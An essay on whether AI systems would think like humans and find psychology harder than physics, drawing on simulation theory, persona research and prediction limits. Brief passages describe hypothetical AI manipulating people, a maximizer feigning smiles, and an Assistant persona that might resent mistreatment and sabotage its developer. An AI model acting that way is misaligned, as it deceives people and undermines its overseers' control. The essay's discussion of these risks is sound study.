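# Would an AI built by humans think like a human, and would it find people harder to understand than physics?

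## The two questions and the argument that joins them

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about whether an AI will think as people do and whether it will find people hard to understand. Suppose, for example, that an AI system watches an office through a camera. A man throws a tennis ball across the room. A moment later he tells a colleague, in front of everyone, that her report was a waste of time. The system has to predict where the ball will land and how the colleague will reply.

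A short formula closely predicts how far the ball will go. If it leaves the hand at speed *v* and angle *θ*, and lands at the height it started from, it travels a distance of *v*² sin(2*θ*)/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A throw of 7 metres per second at 45 degrees goes 5 metres, and air resistance changes that only a little. No comparable formula exists for the colleague's reaction. She may answer coldly, or say nothing and complain to her manager on Monday, depending on what she thinks he meant and how well they already got along. Yet most adults who know her would guess her reaction fairly well, including many who could not calculate the range of the ball.

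The case raises two questions. The first is whether an AI would find psychology harder than physics. It concerns human modelling, which means predicting or explaining what people think, feel and do, by whatever internal method. The second is whether an AI that humans build will think like a human. It concerns human-like thinking, which means resemblance to human thought. Writers on the subject often treat the two questions as one, largely because of an argument that derives an answer to the first from an answer to the second.

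### The argument in steps

1. People design AI systems and train them.
2. So an AI will think in human-like ways.
3. A mind like ours can model people cheaply, by consulting itself.
4. So people will not be especially hard for an AI to model.

The inheritance argument connects step 1 to step 2. It can rest on the designers or on the training data, but it is weak if it rests on the designers alone, because people can evidently build a program that plays the board game Go unlike a human. People designed the Go program AlphaGo Zero, but its training used no human data, as Lin (2026) notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had already played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional would almost never have chosen.

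The training data give the inheritance argument more support. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) argued that training a language model on the internet means training it on human thoughts. He described this as a partial distillation of human minds, where distillation means training one network to reproduce another's behaviour. He therefore expected human-like cognition by default, including human quirks and biases.

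Step 3 draws on simulation theory, the view that we understand others by running our own mental processes on their situation. *Against Simulation* (Saxe, 2005) criticises this view, but first explains its appeal with the example of a water slide. An observer who wants to know where an inner tube will land in the pool can send a miniature tube down a scale model of the slide, without using equations or a theory of momentum. Building the scale model would take a good deal of knowledge, but nobody has to build a model to predict people, because everyone already has a working model of a human mind. This is why step 3 includes the word "cheaply".

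The shortcut is worth more the harder the task is without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI and the target of Cannell's essay, thought the task would be very hard for a human without the shortcut. In *Sympathetic Minds*, on the site Read the Sequences, he wrote that a brain is too complex to understand the way we understand gravity or a car. He argued that a person who observed the parts and built a theory from scratch would not find good hypotheses within a lifetime.

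### Two ways to resist it

One reply is to deny step 2. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* describes an enormous space of possible minds in which all the humans who ever lived occupy a single tiny dot. If an AI comes from a distant part of that space, consulting itself would tell it little about the insulted colleague. It would have to learn about her from the outside, as it does about the ball.

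Another reply does not dispute step 2 but denies that modelling depends on likeness. Yudkowsky also made this reply in the same Read the Sequences essay. A human brain cannot rewire itself at short notice, so it has to use its own machinery to predict someone. Software can set aside computing resources for a model of the person, use different algorithms for it, and keep it apart from the system's own state. The system can then treat this model as one more hypothesis about the environment, though a rather large one.

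Denying step 2 removes the support for the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, because an AI might model people by some other method. Denying that likeness is necessary separates the two questions entirely, so people who believe AI minds will be alien can no longer infer from an AI's strangeness that it will be bad at understanding people. Yudkowsky accepted this. He expected AI minds to be alien and also expected a capable one to predict us well. His position is somewhat strained, because he held that an AI could work out a brain from scratch but a human could not. The difference would have to come from greater capacity, or from more data than one person sees in a lifetime, and the essay contains no estimate of how much of either would be enough.

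Likeness and skill at human modelling therefore allow four combinations.

| | Good at human modelling | Poor at human modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | A tactful manager who knows her staff | A person who assumes that everyone would do what he would do |
| Not human-like | The paperclip maximizer (hypothetical) | Deep Blue, the chess computer |

Predicting what someone will do by imagining yourself in their place works better when the two of you are similar. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares remark that people have died from guessing that someone else would act as they themselves would (*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to their book on AI risk). An AI that predicted humans by asking what it would do in their place would run the same risk. If it resembled us only in part, its predictions would go wrong where it differed from us, and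 it might have no warning of where that was.

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. As long as it needs human cooperation, it treats people as machines with buttons, predicts what each button does, and displays a smile when that helps. Nobody has built such a system. The thought experiment shows that one is conceivable but leaves open whether any practical training method would produce it.

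Deep Blue is a real system with neither property. IBM's computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching vast numbers of positions and scoring them with a fairly simple formula. It had no desire to win and no model of its opponent. After defeating an earlier version in 1996, Kasparov wrote that he had figured out the machine's priorities and adjusted his play, and that it could not do the same to him. Yet one of its pawn sacrifices in that match had struck him as "a wonderful and extremely human move".

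### Four levels of human-like thinking

Kasparov's compliment was fair as a description of the move and quite wrong as a description of how the machine found it. "Human-like" is too coarse a word unless one says in what respect, and four respects matter here:

- Behaviour: what a system does or outputs, including the mistakes it makes.
- Representations: the internal states with which it sorts the world, such as whatever inside a network stands for flattery.
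- Reasoning steps: the intermediate moves that take it from a problem to an answer.
- Motives: what it pursues or avoids, and what drives it to do so.

A system can resemble us at one level and differ at another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives examples from current AI assistants. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as if it were human. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its working, called it incorrect at the start of its reply, then reversed itself. People seldom reason like that. The paper attributes the error to a strong bias towards answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

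Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and others, who found patterns of activity inside a model that respond to text in which humans are being sycophantic. When the researchers injected those patterns into the model, the assistant became sycophantic too. This is good evidence that the model uses the same representations for human characters and for its own replies. However, it may overstate how closely the model resembles a human. Marks and colleagues concede that representations carried over from human text may be easier to interpret than any the model formed later, in which case current methods would mostly find the human-derived ones.

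Motives are the hardest to infer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. The model may have something that works as fear does in us, or it may be reproducing a learned pattern of how frightened people write and blunder. We can't tell which from the transcript alone.

Step 3 may require different levels of likeness in familiar and unfamiliar situations. In a familiar situation, similar behaviour may be enough, because a system that would answer as the colleague does in her place can use its own answer to predict hers. In an unfamiliar situation, the best reason to expect their answers to keep agreeing would be that similar representations, reasoning and motives produced them.

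### How a language model is made

Most of the evidence about current AI concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make them in stages, beginning with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then imposes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, to lower the average penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the capabilities and risks of AI, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or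 hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

People wrote most of that text, and much of it is about people. Marks and colleagues illustrate what predicting it requires with a story that an early, pretraining-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he wants it himself, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. Marks and colleagues say that predicting text well also requires common-sense physics, so a single training objective covers both physics and people.

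In the numbered argument, an AI can model people because it already resembles them. A language model reverses this order. It first learns to model people, because predicting their writing requires it, and any resemblance to them results from that.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text, and post-training turns it into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the procedure rewards some and penalises others. The reward may follow human preferences between answers or come from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly or a sum is right. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Lin stresses that post-training alters the same weights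 that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core.

Marks and colleagues think post-training mainly refines one character, which they call the Assistant, out of the many that the model learned to simulate. Such a character is a persona, as distinct from the system that produces it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, compares the persona to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs we can sensibly discuss even though he isn't real. The company adds that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. This is a developer's impression of its own product, though the developer has seen many training runs.

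Lin, by contrast, lists "LLMs think like humans" among the common misconceptions about language models, along with the opposite claim that they understand nothing. He thinks they are competent at a wide range of tasks but lack unified beliefs or intentions. This only partly conflicts with the view of Marks and colleagues, who attribute a human-like psychology to the persona but are wary of attributing one to the underlying model. They leave open whether post-training also gives the model goals of its own behind the persona. Anthropic reports that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025 and allows that longer training might make models less persona-like. This could happen because an automatic check on a sum rewards any method that gets the right answer, including methods a human wouldn't use.

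### Why alignment theorists care

A system that models people well is better able to persuade and deceive them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. The advantage seems to have come from the amount of information the AIs could deploy, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. The result is therefore weaker evidence of insight into people than it first appears. A system that understands its operators will also know what they meant by a badly worded request. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable AI to know this, but fear that it will not care. Whether an AI thinks like a human also matters because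 it determines whether intuitions about people apply to machines. The If Anyone Builds It supplement rejects the idea that AIs will resent unpaid work, on the ground that intelligence does not require the human circuitry behind vengefulness. Marks and colleagues take the possibility seriously, because a model that has learned how mistreated people behave might portray its Assistant as resentful, and the Assistant might then sabotage its developer.

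## What it means for psychology to be harder to learn than physics

To test whether an AI would find psychology harder than physics, we first have to choose a measure of difficulty. There are at least five, shown here for the thrown ball and the insulted colleague.

| Measure | What it counts | The ball | The colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory length | How much one must write down to predict well enough | One line | Unknown, probably very long |
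| Data | Observations a learner needs to find that theory | A few throws | Years among people, and some acquaintance with her |
| Computation | Work needed to get a prediction out of the theory | A few operations | Unknown, though a human brain manages in seconds |
| Noise ceiling | The best accuracy any predictor could reach | Within centimetres | Unknown, but short of certainty |
| Ease of experiment | How freely one can repeat the event and change one factor | Throw it again | She will remember the first insult |

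The ball looks easier on every measure, but other examples give a different ranking. Weather is also physics, and its basic equations are fairly short, but forecasters need a constant supply of measurements from around the world and some of the largest computers, and they cannot rerun a storm with one factor changed. A couple can announce in January that they will both be in a certain church at two o'clock on a Saturday in June, and their friends can rely on it, although no forecaster can tell them in January whether it will rain that day.

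### Everyday and scientific knowledge

Each field also has an everyday level and a scientific one. Intuitive physics, the untaught ability to predict how objects move, fall and collide, lets a child catch a ball. Research physics lets an engineer put a satellite into orbit. Folk psychology, the untaught ability to predict people from their beliefs, desires and feelings, lets everyone in an office predict that a colleague will be offended. Scientific psychology tries to explain, for example, why children learn new languages more easily than adults. People who call physics harder may be comparing research physics with folk psychology, while those who call psychology harder are usually comparing the two sciences.

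Children seem to think psychology is easier to understand than other sciences from an early age. Keil, Lockhart and Schlegel (2010), in *A Bump on a Bump?*, chose familiar phenomena from physics, chemistry, biology, psychology and economics that adults had found equally difficult to explain. They asked people from kindergarten to college how hard each was to understand, using questions such as why eggs turn solid when cooked and why it is hard to follow two people talking at once. According to *Unraveling the "obviousness" bias in psychology* (2011), a blog post about the research, children from second to eighth grade rated the psychology questions as much easier than the others. The blog post says kindergartners rated all the sciences as equally hard, but Northern Public Radio (2014) reported that they too found natural science harder.

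The college students' ratings showed no such bias, but this is less informative than it looks, because adults' own judgements had determined which questions went into the study. A more informative result is that adults also rated psychology as easier when Keil and colleagues asked how easily someone could figure out the answers just by living and watching things. These ratings are opinions about how hard the subjects are for a human living among humans, so they are a poor guide to how hard a machine would find them.

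AI researchers found a related mismatch when they tried to program such abilities. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that computers did well early on at tasks adults find demanding, such as chess, and badly at things a small child does easily. *Math Hard, Society Easy?* (2010), another blog post on the Keil study, makes this connection by contrasting multiplication, which is easy for a computer, with recognising emotions on faces and telling a dog from a cat. It argues that we underrate the second kind of task because we cannot write down how we do it. Software now tells dogs from cats very well, but the explanation has held up better than the examples. A task feels easy when the brain already has good machinery for it, and that machinery may be very complicated.

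### Judging a field by its easiest solved problem

Herrmann, Mohseni and Orona Avakian apply a similar idea to whole sciences in *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*. Astronomers predicted the position of Comet NEOWISE months in advance, while political scientists with sophisticated models often get elections wrong. Herrmann and his co-authors argue that some of this gap would appear even if the two fields' problems were equally hard, so the usual explanation, that people are more complex than comets, would not account for all of it.

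In their model, a field is a set *D* of prediction tasks. Each task *t* has a hardness *H*(*t*), which is lower when scientists perform better on the task. People in the model judge a field by its most successful prediction, so the field's apparent hardness is the smallest *H*(*t*) in *D*. A field with more tasks therefore tends to look easier, because it is more likely to include a very easy one.

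Suppose, for example, that the hardness of each task is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that all *n* tasks are harder than *x* is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the expected hardness of the easiest task, 1/(*n* + 1). That is about 0.01 for a field free to try 100 tasks and about 0.09 for a field limited to 10. By this measure, the second field looks about nine times as hard, although the average task in each has a hardness of 0.5.

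This is called the Rigid Demands hypothesis. A physicist who cannot predict the motion of individual gas particles can study temperature, pressure and volume instead. An education researcher is less free to change the question when policymakers want to know whether a particular programme will raise pupils' future earnings.

Their other hypothesis, Fruit in the Hand, is that evolution has already solved many of the easy problems about people, so nobody counts them as science. Anyone can predict that if someone in a room of quietly working philosophers suddenly screams and smashes a glass of water against the wall, the others will stop writing and look up, startled. This prediction is more reliable than many in the scientific literature, but a psychologist would get no credit for it. In the example with 10 tasks, removing the easiest makes the second easiest the field's best result, which raises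 the expected hardness of that result from about 0.09 to 2/11, or about 0.18. Removing a task at random would raise it only to 0.10.

These effects depend on the assumption that people judge a field by its best results. If they judged it by its average task, the fields with 100 and 10 tasks would look equally hard, and losing the easiest task would raise the smaller field's average difficulty only from 0.50 to about 0.55. Herrmann and colleagues accept that other choices could lead to other conclusions, but they expect the result to hold if people look at, for example, a field's top five predictions. It holds in the uniform case, where the five easiest tasks have an average difficulty of 0.03 in the larger field and 0.27 in the smaller.

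The paper does not claim that its two hypotheses explain much of the actual gap between psychology and physics. It gives about a 50% chance that together they explain more than 1% of the variance between disciplines, and much less than a 1% chance that they explain more than half.

Readers raised some good objections to the essay. One pointed out that evolution has given us folk physics too. We can picture the path of a thrown rock and say roughly where a dropped apple will land, so the easy tasks should be removed from the physicists' list as well. Another argued that physicists succeeded in explaining what they set out to explain, how the heavens and thrown objects move, and did not swap those questions for easier ones. The authors replied that laboratories abandon vast numbers of questions that nobody remembers, but agreed that their hypotheses account for only a modest part of the difference.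 A third commenter blamed weaker researchers in the social sciences, then acknowledged that this doesn't explain why the stronger ones went into physics.

Fruit in the Hand matters more for AI than those percentages suggest. The history of psychology records what was difficult for scientists who could already predict the startled philosophers' reactions. A machine without folk psychology would also have to learn to make such predictions, so the history understates its task. The machine may also lack intuitive physics, in which case the history of physics understates its task too.

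### How long the theory has to be

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought psychologists were wrong to imitate physics. In an interview with Web of Stories, he described the progress of physics as "a series of miracles", in which things that looked complicated turned out to follow almost completely from three laws of Newton or four of Maxwell, equations that would fit on one page. Psychologists who tried the same approach did less well, and one of them, Hull, had something like 120 laws by the time he gave up.

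Minsky and his collaborator Seymour Papert concluded that people have many ways to think, including logic, analogy and trial and error, and that something above them decides which to use. There might be a dozen or a hundred. If they are right, even the shortest adequate theory of psychology will be long, so even a more intelligent theorist could not reduce it to one page.

Herrmann and colleagues roughly compare the scale of problems in physics and psychology. Predicting how bodies move under gravity takes seven numbers for each body: three for position, three for velocity and one for mass. The Sun and eight planets therefore need 63. Recognising faces, which people do without thinking, took neural networks with many millions of parameters. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the 63 numbers leave out the law of gravity itself and the networks were probably much larger than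 necessary. Recognising a face is also a different task from predicting what a person will do.

Minsky added that the equations of physics describe what all things have in common, not particular things. This is why a short theory may be of little use. The laws of physics apply to the colleague's brain, so in principle they already cover her reply. But to use them, a predictor would need to know the state of billions of neurons and carry out a calculation far beyond any existing computer. In practice, a predictor needs a coarser theory that can safely leave out most of the detail, as the gas laws leave out individual particles. Folk psychology is a theory of that kind, and people use it without being able to write it down.

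### Experiments and feedback

Even a short theory can be hard to find if nobody can test it properly. *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences* (2026) compares laboratory work in the natural sciences with dataset analysis in the social sciences. Any experiment depends on auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions about things like the apparatus and the data analysis, and the result may be misleading if one of them is false. Modern particle physics relies on millions of these assumptions, but physicists can take a detector apart and test each piece. An economist working with someone else's dataset can do little of this testing and has to choose among many analyses that seem equally reasonable. Estimates then vary so much between studies that later researchers cannot build on them.

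The paper also notes that particle physics has run into similar obstacles, because the experiments it now needs are extremely difficult or impossible. Questions that suit laboratory experiments are therefore easier to answer, and physics has had more of them.

People, unlike comets, also react to theories about themselves. Herrmann and colleagues agreed with a commenter who raised this problem, known as reflexivity, and gave Marxism and Keynesian economics as examples of theories that changed the behaviour they described. *Reflexivity and fragility*, a philosophical paper, argues that fragility is a bigger problem than reflexivity. A relation is fragile if it holds only intermittently or fleetingly, whether or not a theory caused the change. A learner would also need more data if relations were fragile, since some of what it observed last year would no longer apply.

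Human experts often do badly at judging people. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reproduces a list by Shanteau of professions whose members perform well or poorly. Those who perform well include astronomers, physicists, test pilots and livestock judges, while those who perform poorly include clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and behavioural researchers. Shanteau attributed the difference largely to feedback. Weather forecasters, who also perform well despite their difficult subject, repeat the same task and soon find out whether they were right. A parole officer may wait years to learn how a case turned out, and never learns what a prisoner who stayed inside would have done if released.

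The experts' poor record does not show that people are unpredictable. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, report that statistical rules, often very simple ones, match human experts on a very wide range of prediction problems and typically beat them. When a simple rule predicts people better than an expert does, the expert failed to use information that was available. Such cases are also some evidence against Minsky's view, because they suggest that a narrow question about people may have a short answer even if psychology as a whole does not.

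### How little data a strong reasoner might need

All this evidence comes from human scientists, and a much stronger reasoner might learn far more from the same observations. Yudkowsky argued this in *That Alien Message*, a short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one every second, in what looks like a binary code. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, leaving a grid of 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte.

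Scientists study the grid for years and narrow the possibilities to two leading theories, one of which is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives, which fits small movements in that space but doesn't fit the rival theory. The third grid provides information about accelerations, and the scientists have to make a major revision. By the fifth, they can predict the new picture almost exactly. The humans, who represent an AI, turn out to be living in a simulation, and the grids are successive frames of something like a video from the aliens outside it, who are much slower and duller and represent us.

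Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The third frame matters because calculating an acceleration takes three positions, whereas two give only a velocity.

Yudkowsky said only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's theory. For an apple near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's prediction by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The superintelligence would have to get the idea from mathematics, and the apple's fall would merely be consistent with it.

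Yudkowsky accepted a theoretical limit on learning from data. One more bit of observation cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so a theory that starts with a probability of 2⁻ᵏ will typically need about *k* bits of relevant evidence to become as likely as not. His ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that covers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. A hypothesis that takes *L* bits to write as a program starts at roughly 2⁻ᴸ.

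In this scheme, longer theories need more data. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws governing the apple take 1,000 bits to state and an adequate theory of human beings takes a billion. About 1,000 relevant bits could be enough to learn the laws, and a single video frame contains far more bits than that. The theory of human beings would need something like a billion relevant bits. A billion bits is only 125 megabytes, far less than the text on the internet, so even a very long theory of people might be learnable. But the evidence has to be relevant, and few of the billions of bits an office camera records concern what the man and his colleague said to each other last year.

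The humans in the story work out the physics from a handful of frames. They start on the aliens' psychology only after millennia of further frames, once they can see the aliens making signs with their tentacles. They then work it out, and Yudkowsky remarks that this is not very difficult because the aliens aren't very bright. A story cannot prove anything about real learning, but in this one even an easy psychology needs much more data than physics.

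It also needs a great deal of thinking. Solomonoff induction requires infinite computing power, and the people in the story spend ten years on each frame. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong against the view that scarce data alone must hold a superintelligence back, but it does not show how close a machine with finite computing power could come to Solomonoff induction.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

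Extra intelligence helps little with some questions because the necessary information is missing. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger and Johnson, bases this argument on chaos. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. After about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

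Even when forecasters can't predict the exact course of a chaotic system like the weather, they can often predict its statistics, such as typical July temperatures. Heninger and Johnson warn that this can fail too, because the statistics of some systems also change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though they do not always do so. It is not yet known whether this chaos spreads through the whole brain and affects what people do. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. Other aspects are still predictable, such as the wedding guests turning up in June. They will do so whatever their individual neurons do in the meantime, because people correct for small disturbances to keep an appointment.

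The noise ceiling is hard to quantify in either field. The closest Herrmann and colleagues come is to compare *R*², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. They quote Ozili, who writes that researchers in the pure sciences usually dismiss a model with an *R*² below 0.6, while social scientists may accept 0.1. If 40% of the variation in an outcome were pure chance, no model could reliably exceed 0.6. But Ozili's figures describe what researchers accept, so the true ceiling in social science could be far above 0.1. The results on simple statistical rules suggest that human judgement, at least, often falls short of that ceiling.

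Sotala makes a similar point about intelligence in general, arguing that prediction has real limits but that humans are not necessarily close to them. Several commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay added that an AI could get its way without precise forecasts. A good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without calculating its whole path. Similarly, people manipulate one another every day without knowing exactly what the other person will say next. This works only while the manipulator can keep watching and adjusting. One commenter suggested that if chaos in the mind does weaken an AI's influence over time, a nature retreat might be enough to end it.

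## Understanding other people by using one's own mind

Step 3 of the argument, that a mind like ours can model people with little effort by using its own mind, rests on a single example, humans. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether even humans work this way. If humans don't, an AI could reason and decide much as we do and still need separate knowledge about people.

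### A theory of people or a trial run

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind". They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe another creature's mental states directly, and because attributing such states helps to predict what the creature will do. Theory-theory is the view that people understand one another by applying a body of knowledge about minds. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman took the word "theory" literally, arguing that children form theories about minds and revise them in response to evidence, as scientists do. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, use it more loosely, for any stored body of information about how minds work, even if that information is held in a neural network's connection strengths and nobody could write it out as sentences. In this loose sense, much of what a language model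 learns about people in pretraining would count as a theory.

On the rival view, we need no general information about what makes other people tick because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* puts it, "We just do the ticking for them." According to the same entry, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed this view independently in 1986. Heal called the process "replication", but Gordon's word, "simulation", lasted. Alvin Goldman became one of the view's most influential defenders.

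Stich and Nichols describe how people could use their own minds to predict what others will do. Normally your decision-making system takes in your beliefs and desires and sends its decisions to the systems that control your movements. To predict someone else, you disconnect it from those systems and feed it pretend beliefs and desires meant to match the other person's, then use its decision as your prediction. The method works if the other person's decision-making system is similar to yours and the pretend beliefs and desires are close to that person's real ones.

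The shortcut does not work for physical objects, which is why Saxe's observer needed a scale model of the water slide. An engineer who only imagines a new plane in a wind tunnel has no plane to observe, so she has to rely on what she already knows about planes.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised a case that fits both accounts. Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone expects Mr Tees to be more upset.

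A simulator imagines wanting to catch the plane, running up to the desk and hearing that it has just gone. These pretend inputs go into whatever normally produces the simulator's own disappointment, and they produce stronger disappointment than imagining that the plane left thirty minutes ago. The simulator then attributes this stronger disappointment to Mr Tees, and can do so without ever having noticed that near misses hurt more.

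A theorist starts from a stored principle, perhaps that people mind a loss more when they can easily imagine having avoided it. It is easier to imagine making up five minutes than thirty, so Mr Tees will mind more. A creature that had never been disappointed could follow this reasoning, but it would first have to acquire the principle, along with others for emotions such as embarrassment and jealousy.

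Gordon thought theory-theory was extravagant because, if our own thinking already follows certain rules, a second copy of those rules for predicting other people seems redundant. Stich and Nichols replied that simulation is no simpler overall, since a simulator needs extra machinery to supply pretend inputs and to keep the output from turning into action. They also pointed out that children quickly acquire grammar and an everyday grasp of physical objects, which are very complex and can't be acquired by simulation. Children could presumably learn a theory of people too.

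### Predictions that a simulation should get right

Both accounts give the same answer about Mr Tees, so his case cannot help us choose between them. A better test is a case in which the human mind has some quirk that most people don't know about. A simulation would reproduce the quirk, because it uses the same mental processes. A theory that left the quirk out would give the wrong answer. Stich and Nichols found many such cases in social psychology, and in all of them people make the wrong prediction.

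In one experiment, shoppers judged the quality of nightgowns or pantyhose laid out in a row, without knowing that the items were identical. They strongly preferred the items furthest to the right. People who hear about the set-up usually expect that they would see no difference and pick one at random. The shoppers denied that position had influenced them, often with some annoyance.

In another experiment, researchers sold one-dollar lottery tickets and later offered to buy them back. Buyers who had been handed a ticket asked for $1.96 on average, while those who had picked their own asked for $8.67. Stich asked several large undergraduate classes what they would do, and almost nobody predicted this difference.

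In the third example, experimenters convinced people that they were very good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the evidence was phony. Many went on believing in their talent, and observers who had watched the whole episode believed in it even more firmly. A generation of social psychologists had assumed that explaining the trick would undo the belief.

A defender of simulation can reply that the predictions failed because the imagined situations differed from the real ones. Reading about a row of nightgowns is different from handling them one after another. Stich also asked his students to imagine both kinds of ticket buyer, which drew their attention to a difference that ought not to matter, whereas each real buyer experienced only one situation. This reply is less convincing for the suicide notes, because the psychologists who wrongly expected the belief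 to disappear had run such experiments themselves and knew the situation in detail.

People are bad at predicting their own behaviour, and this may be because they consult a theory of themselves, which can be wrong, instead of using the mental processes that would make the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* reports that Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found people mispredicting their behaviour in exactly the circumstances where they also made up explanations for it.

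### The mistakes children make

A characteristic error of simulation is egocentric prediction, which happens when you fail to replace your own beliefs with the other person's. Young children make this error in the Maxi test, in which Maxi leaves some chocolate in one place and someone moves it to another while he is away. They predict that he will look where the chocolate is now. Researchers now also give versions of this test to language models.

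Stich and Nichols argued that theory-theory explains this equally well. A child might have learned how beliefs lead to actions without yet having learned where beliefs come from, and might assume that everyone's beliefs match the facts.

They thought other errors were much harder for simulation theory to explain. In experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, two children sat facing each other across a closed box. Most three-year-olds, and some four-year-olds, said that the other child did not know what was inside, even when that child had just looked. In a further experiment, they agreed that the other child had looked but still often denied that she knew. Four-year-olds also made a subtler mistake. Both children saw that a container held only one kind of sweet, and the experimenter then said that one had gone into a bag. The four-year-olds worked out what was in the bag but denied that the other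 child could know without seeing the transfer.

These children failed to credit someone else with a step of reasoning that they had just taken themselves, so their mistake was not egocentric. It is an odd mistake to make if they were using their own reasoning as the model. It makes sense if they had learned that seeing leads to knowing, but not yet that inference does too. By the age of six, most answered correctly.

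### Mixed accounts

These results count against the idea that people predict one another entirely by simulation, but people may still simulate some of the time. Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, accepted an example from the psychologist Paul Harris. To guess whether other English speakers will find a sentence grammatical, you will surely read it, see how it sounds to you and assume they will agree. It would be strange to keep a second grammar in your head just for predicting their judgements. Similarly, to predict who your wife will say was the third President of the United States, you recall who you think it was.

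Stich and Nichols were less sure how people predict each other's inferences. Sven, for example, believes that all Italians like pasta, and he meets Maria, who is Italian. To predict that he will think Maria likes pasta, you might run his premises through your own reasoning and attribute the conclusion to him, even if you know Italians who dislike it. Or you might apply a theory about how people reason. They thought that only careful experiments could show which explanation is right.

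In both examples, you use simulation to work out what someone believes. You still need either a theory or a further simulation to predict what the person will do based on those beliefs. Other researchers also moved towards a mixture of the two. The developmental psychologist Josef Perner, once an opponent of simulation theory, later defended a hybrid. *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols's reply to Heal's version of simulation theory, includes a section on why it is "Not Useful to Ask 'Who Wins?'".

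### Using a human mind on something else

Yudkowsky (2008) took the simulation side for granted in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that "querying your own human brain works fine" for predicting other humans. Humans evolved to compete and cooperate with one another, and every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was human, so they never needed a way to check whether another mind resembled their own.

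The habit fails when people apply it to anything else that produces purposeful-looking results. Yudkowsky's example is William Paley, an eighteenth-century theologian who tried to explain the complex order of living things. Paley asked, in effect, what would lead a mind like his to make such things, and concluded that somebody had designed them. Darwin later showed that the cause was natural selection, which has no mind.

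Yudkowsky's warning is a little too strong if it means that using one's own mind to predict a different kind of mind always fails. A dog owner who expects a hungry dog to go to its bowl will usually be right, because people and dogs both get hungry. Stich and Nichols's example of the shoppers shows either that the method sometimes fails among humans too, or that humans use it less than Yudkowsky supposed.

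### Autistic and non-autistic people

If consulting one's own mind is an important part of understanding others, people should better understand those who resemble them. Autism is one way to test this. Clinicians define autism partly by difficulties with social communication, which they have traditionally attributed to the autistic person. *On the ontological status of autism* (Milton, 2012) instead described a "double empathy problem", in which autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Milton thought the breakdown might feel more severe to non-autistic people because it is unusual for them and routine for autistic people.

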